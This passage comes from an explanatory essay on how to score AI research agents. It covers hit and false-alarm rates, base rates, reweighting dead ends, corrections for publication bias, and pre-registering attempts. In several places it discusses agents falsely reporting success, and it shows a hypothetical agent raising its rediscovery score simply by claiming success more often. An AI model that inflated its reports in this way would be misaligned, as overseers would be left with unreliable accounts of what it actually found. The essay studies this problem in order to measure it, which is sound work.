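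Hit rate = 1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88 percent

False-alarm rate = 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent

The rediscovery score rises from 50 to 88 percent. But at a base rate of 5 percent, the share of reports that are true falls from 21 to about 15 percent, and each true success takes about 69 runs instead of 40. The hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the compute needed must therefore all be calculated for the same number of runs.

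### Adding dead ends and reweighting them

The most direct way to measure *f* is to add dead ends to the benchmark. They don't have to appear in their natural proportion, which would require 1,900 dead ends for 100 successes if only one direction in 20 succeeds.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, faced this problem in research on war. Their data covered pairs of countries in each year since the Second World War, and only 1,042 of 303,814 observations, or 0.34 percent, were of pairs at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then weighting each group to restore its natural share. If a fraction *s* of the tasks in a benchmark are successes, the weights are:

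Weight of each success = *p* / *s*

Weight of each dead end = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*)

Suppose a benchmark has 100 successes and 100 dead ends, while the natural base rate is 5 percent.

| | Tasks | Agent reports success | Weight | Weighted reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 100 | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Dead ends | 100 | 10 | 1.9 | 19 |

Weighting lowers the share of reports that are true from 83 percent (50 of 60) to 21 percent (5 of 24), which matches the formula. The agent's accuracy rises from 70 to 88 percent, because most of the weight is now on dead ends and the agent rejects 90 percent of those. An agent that rejected every direction would be 95 percent accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure to report when successes are rare.

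A hundred dead ends give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Ten false alarms in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 5.5 to 17.4 percent, so the share of reports that are true could be from 13 to 32 percent even if *p* and *h* were exactly right. King and Zeng suggest starting with equal numbers of the rare and common types, then adding more of the common type until the estimate is precise enough, though seldom beyond two to five times the number of the rare type. In this example, if both kinds of task require the same resources, about three dead ends per success would give the most precise estimate of the share of reports that are true.

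The dead ends also have to come from the same population as the successes. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have liver cancer. The two groups also differ in whether they see doctors and get tested. One solution is to compare the patients with people who took the same test and turned out to be healthy.

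A benchmark with successes from conference papers and dead ends from an agent's logs would have the same flaw. The successes might be more ambitious or better described, and an agent could learn to tell the two apart by their style. Taking both from one project would be better, for example from the ideas that passed DeepScientist's filter and were properly tested. The base rate could then come from that project too, although the corrected score would apply only to ideas of that kind.

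Designers can create some dead ends themselves. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend negative controls, which means running the whole procedure on cases where there is nothing to find. For example, a designer could add a column of shuffled numbers to a dataset, describe it as a new measurement, and ask the agent whether it improves predictions. The column contains no information, so better programming couldn't have made it useful. This test would show how often an agent mistakes luck for improvement, but it wouldn't catch an agent that uses weak baselines, so it would probably underestimate the false-alarm rate on real ideas.

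### Estimating the failures that nobody published

If no project has kept records of its failures, statisticians can try to estimate how many are missing. *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis* (Hedges, 1992) treats a study's chance of publication as a step function of its *p*-value, the usual measure of statistical significance. For example, journals might publish every significant result and one in ten of the others. Statisticians can then use the published results and the publication probabilities to infer what the full set of studies looked like.

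*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) shows how to estimate these probabilities. One method compares original studies with their replications. If publication didn't depend on the result, and the two studies were the same size, cases where only the original was significant would be as common as cases where only the replication was. How strongly journals and authors favour significant results can be estimated from how far the first kind of case outnumbers the second. In experimental economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy estimate that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In research on the minimum wage, they estimate that results showing a significant loss of jobs were only about three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

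They can estimate the probabilities only up to a common factor. If journals published half as many papers of every kind, the published results would look the same. This doesn't prevent a rough estimate of the share of positive results, which depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities:

Odds of a positive result in all studies = odds in published studies / publication ratio

No study has measured this ratio for machine learning, but one can borrow it from psychology to see how the calculation works. The rates that Scheel and colleagues report in *An Excess of Positive Results*, 96 percent for standard papers and 44 percent for Registered Reports, correspond to odds of 24 and 0.79, so the ratio is about 30.5. For fluid equations, the 220 positive and 12 mixed abstracts that McGreivy and Hakim counted give odds of 18.3. Then:

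18.3 / 30.5 = 0.6

0.6 / (1 + 0.6) ≈ 37 percent

This suggests that 37 percent of all the studies, published or not, had positive results. But the estimate depends on several assumptions, some of which are probably false:

- Psychologists test equally promising hypotheses in Registered Reports and standard papers.
- The gap between the two formats comes only from unpublished failures, and not from researchers trying several analyses until one works.
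- Machine learning researchers withhold failures at the same rate as psychologists.
- The 12 mixed abstracts count as negative. None of the abstracts was purely negative, and with a count of zero the formula gives 100 percent whatever the ratio.
- Every project that someone started produced a result that could have been published.

The answer depends heavily on the borrowed ratio alone. The ratio of three from minimum wage research would put the share of positive results at 86 percent. O'Mahony's more closely matched comparison of the two psychology formats, 78 against 46 percent, gives a ratio of about 4.2 and a share of 81 percent.

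Even a correct figure would be the share of studies that *reported* a positive result, which isn't the base rate. Suppose that researchers in this field report success on 80 percent of good directions and, because of weak baselines, on 30 percent of dead ends. If 37.5 percent of all their studies are positive, the base rate is:

(0.375 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 15 percent

The 80 and 30 percent figures are made up, but false successes on roughly this scale are plausible because the standard solver won seven of the ten comparisons that McGreivy and Hakim repeated. The 37 percent therefore only illustrates the method and isn't suitable for use in the yield formula.

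### A selection model for machine learning results

In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) built a selection model for studies that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders. In this literature, reported accuracy tends to fall as the number of patients rises, although more data should not make a properly trained model worse. They attribute this to overfitting and publication bias. Scores from small studies vary more by chance, so if teams publish only high scores, the published small studies will be those whose scores were most inflated by chance.

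They model the accuracy that a team measures with *n* patients as:

Accuracy = *A* + *αn*^*β* + noise

*A* is the accuracy that the method would approach with unlimited data. Both *α* and *β* are negative, so accuracy rises towards *A* as *n* grows. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, and its average is above zero because teams tune their models to the test data. A team publishes only if its accuracy exceeds a threshold. Saidi and colleagues then look for the curve whose predicted results, excluding those below the threshold, best match the published ones.

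The method recovered the right curve in simulations, but Saidi and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to check on real data. For diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, they estimated a limit of 88 percent, with an interval of 84 to 96 percent. A later study of 85,721 scans reported 91 percent, which is within that interval. For autism, they estimated a limit of 87 percent, with an interval of 80 to 93 percent, but a later study of about 1,000 people reported only 75 percent. They suggest that a better model could score higher on that dataset, but their correction may also have been too small.

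A similar model could improve the answer keys of rediscovery tasks by estimating how large a published improvement really is. But many machine learning papers would be hard to include because they report a single score with no measure of how much it varies between runs. A model of the published literature also can't be used to estimate *f*, because *f* depends on what the agent does when there is nothing to find.

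### Recording attempts before anyone knows the results

Selection models are needed only because nobody counted the failures. McGreivy and Hakim recommend registering experiments in advance and adopting Registered Reports in machine learning. Andrews and Kasy note that registration shows that an unpublished study exists, even if its result stays hidden.

For AI agents, this record-keeping could be nearly automatic. Before each attempt, the agent's software would record the direction, the baseline, the test for success and the computing budget. It would add the outcome afterwards, and nobody could delete the entry. Recording the plan first matters because a laboratory that decides afterwards what counted as an attempt can dismiss a failure as a pilot run.

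*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes software that does part of this. Every hypothesis test must update a running statistical record, and the software adjusts for the number of tests to limit the share of reported findings that are false. This protects against chance results, but not against a weak baseline or a leak of test data, which can make a bad idea look good on every run. Kamitani and Shirakawa similarly argue that registration helps when researchers pick the best of many analyses, but that only independent verification helps when the answers have leaked into the analysis.

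A complete register would make much of the earlier algebra unnecessary, because the yield and the true share could be calculated without knowing the base rate, the hit rate or the false-alarm rate. Suppose the register lists 1,000 directions and the agent reports 120 successes. If an independent team checks all 120 and confirms 25, the yield is 25 in 1,000, or 2.5 percent, and the true share is 25 in 120, or 21 percent.

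To estimate those three numbers as well, the team would have to re-test some of the 880 directions that the agent reported as failures. If it picked 200 of them at random and found that about six worked, it would estimate roughly 25 missed successes among the 880. The base rate would then be about 50 in 1,000 and the hit rate about 25 in 50. This second check takes a lot of work, but the weak tests in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues showed why agents' negative reports should be checked.

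### Problems with the numbers that go into the formula

There is no agreed population of research directions, which is one reason the success rates of DeepScientist and the other projects varied so much. Agents may also draw their ideas from a different population than people do. Bao and colleagues found that every language model they tested proposed hypotheses of no effect less often than scientists did, so a base rate measured on human ideas may not apply to agents' ideas.

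It is probably best to publish *h* and *f* separately and let each laboratory supply its own *p*. For ideas like DeepScientist's, a laboratory could use a *p* of 2 to 5 percent. The invented agent would then need between 40 and 100 attempts per true success, and between 9 and 21 percent of its reports would be true. These ranges are wide but more informative than the single figure of 50 percent.

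Reweighting assumes, however, that an agent's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same when the proportion of directions that work changes. If an agent noticed that half the tasks in a benchmark had a positive answer, it might report success more readily there than in a laboratory where almost everything fails. Benchmark designers could test for this by drawing tasks from the same set and varying the proportion that have a positive answer.

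Dividing directions into those that work and those that don't is also a simplification. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* discusses how Ioannidis's framework treats every hypothesis as either true or false. In machine learning, a modification might improve a score by 5 percent, 0.5 percent or 0.005 percent. If any improvement counts as a success, the base rate may be high, but most of the successes will be too small to detect. If only improvements of at least 1 percent count, all three numbers change. All three must therefore be based on the same minimum improvement, and the laboratory should choose one it would care about.

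Poor execution makes some good directions look like failures, as happened to SOAP on the NanoGPT speedrun. Wang and colleagues classified the reasons agents missed published findings, which included unsound implementations, experiments that were too small, endless loops and stopping before running anything.

Suppose that 10 percent of the supposed dead ends in a benchmark actually work. The invented agent would correctly report success on half of these and falsely on a tenth of the rest, so its measured false-alarm rate would be:

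0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 14 percent

The estimated true share would fall from 21 to 16 percent, and the agent would look less reliable partly because it had succeeded on tasks where others failed. The error would be larger for a better agent, because it would succeed on more of the mislabeled tasks.

The hit rate on published successes may also differ from the hit rate on ordinary ones. Spotlight papers may involve harder methods than the small improvements that make up most successful work, in which case the benchmark understates *h*. But published effects tend to be large and clear, which makes them easier to find. At a base rate of 5 percent, an agent needs 67 attempts per success if its hit rate on ordinary successes is 30 percent, and 29 if it is 70 percent. Designers could estimate that hit rate by including small successes from a laboratory's own records in the benchmark.

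Laboratories have the best records of failures, but they have good reasons to keep them private, since competitors could learn from a list of failed ideas what to avoid. A laboratory could instead run agents on its own past projects and publish only the number of good directions, the number of dead ends, and how often each agent reported success in each group. Outsiders would have to trust that the laboratory hadn't left out its most embarrassing projects, unless it had registered them all beforehand.

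### Whether rankings survive without a correction

Someone choosing between two agents can ignore the inflation in their scores if both agents work on the same assigned directions and only the yield matters. The yield is *ph*, and the base rate *p* is the same for both agents, so the agent with the higher hit rate *h* also has the higher yield at any base rate.

The argument can fail once false reports have a cost. Suppose the base rate is 5 percent, and compare two invented agents.

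| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| True successes per 1,000 directions | 30 | 25 |
| False reports per 1,000 directions | 190 | About 48 |
| True share of reported successes | 14% | 34% |

Agent A wins on a rediscovery benchmark and finds five more true successes than agent B, but it also produces about 142 more false reports. If a true success is worth the effort of checking ten reports, A's successes are worth 300 checks and its reports take 220 checks, for a net gain of 80. B's successes are worth 250 checks and its reports take about 72, for a net gain of about 178. At that value per success, A is the better choice only if more than one direction in seven succeeds. At a base rate of 5 percent, a true success would have to be worth about 30 checks for A to be the better choice.

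Such reversals may be uncommon if more capable agents are better at both finding real results and rejecting false ones. The rates calculated earlier from Bansal and colleagues' data fit that pattern, because the three models rank in the same order on both measures. But three models are a small sample, and the rates concern their predictions about their own ideas.

Reversals are more likely between agents that differ mainly in how readily they claim success. The two prompts in *SoundnessBench* differed in this way, with the strict prompt producing fewer correct and fewer false approvals than the ordinary one. On a test using only sound proposals, the more lenient prompt would always score higher.

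Ioannidis's model of bias shows how an agent could rise in the ranking without getting any better. Suppose the original hypothetical agent starts reporting success in 10 percent of the cases where it would otherwise have reported failure. Its hit rate rises from 50 to 55 percent and its false-alarm rate from 10 to 19 percent. On tasks that ask only whether an effect exists, its rediscovery score improves by five points, but at a base rate of 5 percent, the share of its reported successes that are true falls from 21 to 13 percent.

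If agents choose their own directions, a rediscovery benchmark can rank them in the wrong order even by yield. At a base rate of 5 percent, an agent with a hit rate of 60 percent that pursues every idea needs about 33 attempts per true success. An agent with a hit rate of 50 percent needs only 11.5 if it uses the filter that keeps 80 percent of true ideas and 20 percent of false ones. The benchmark would rank the first agent higher because it doesn't test whether agents can turn down ideas.
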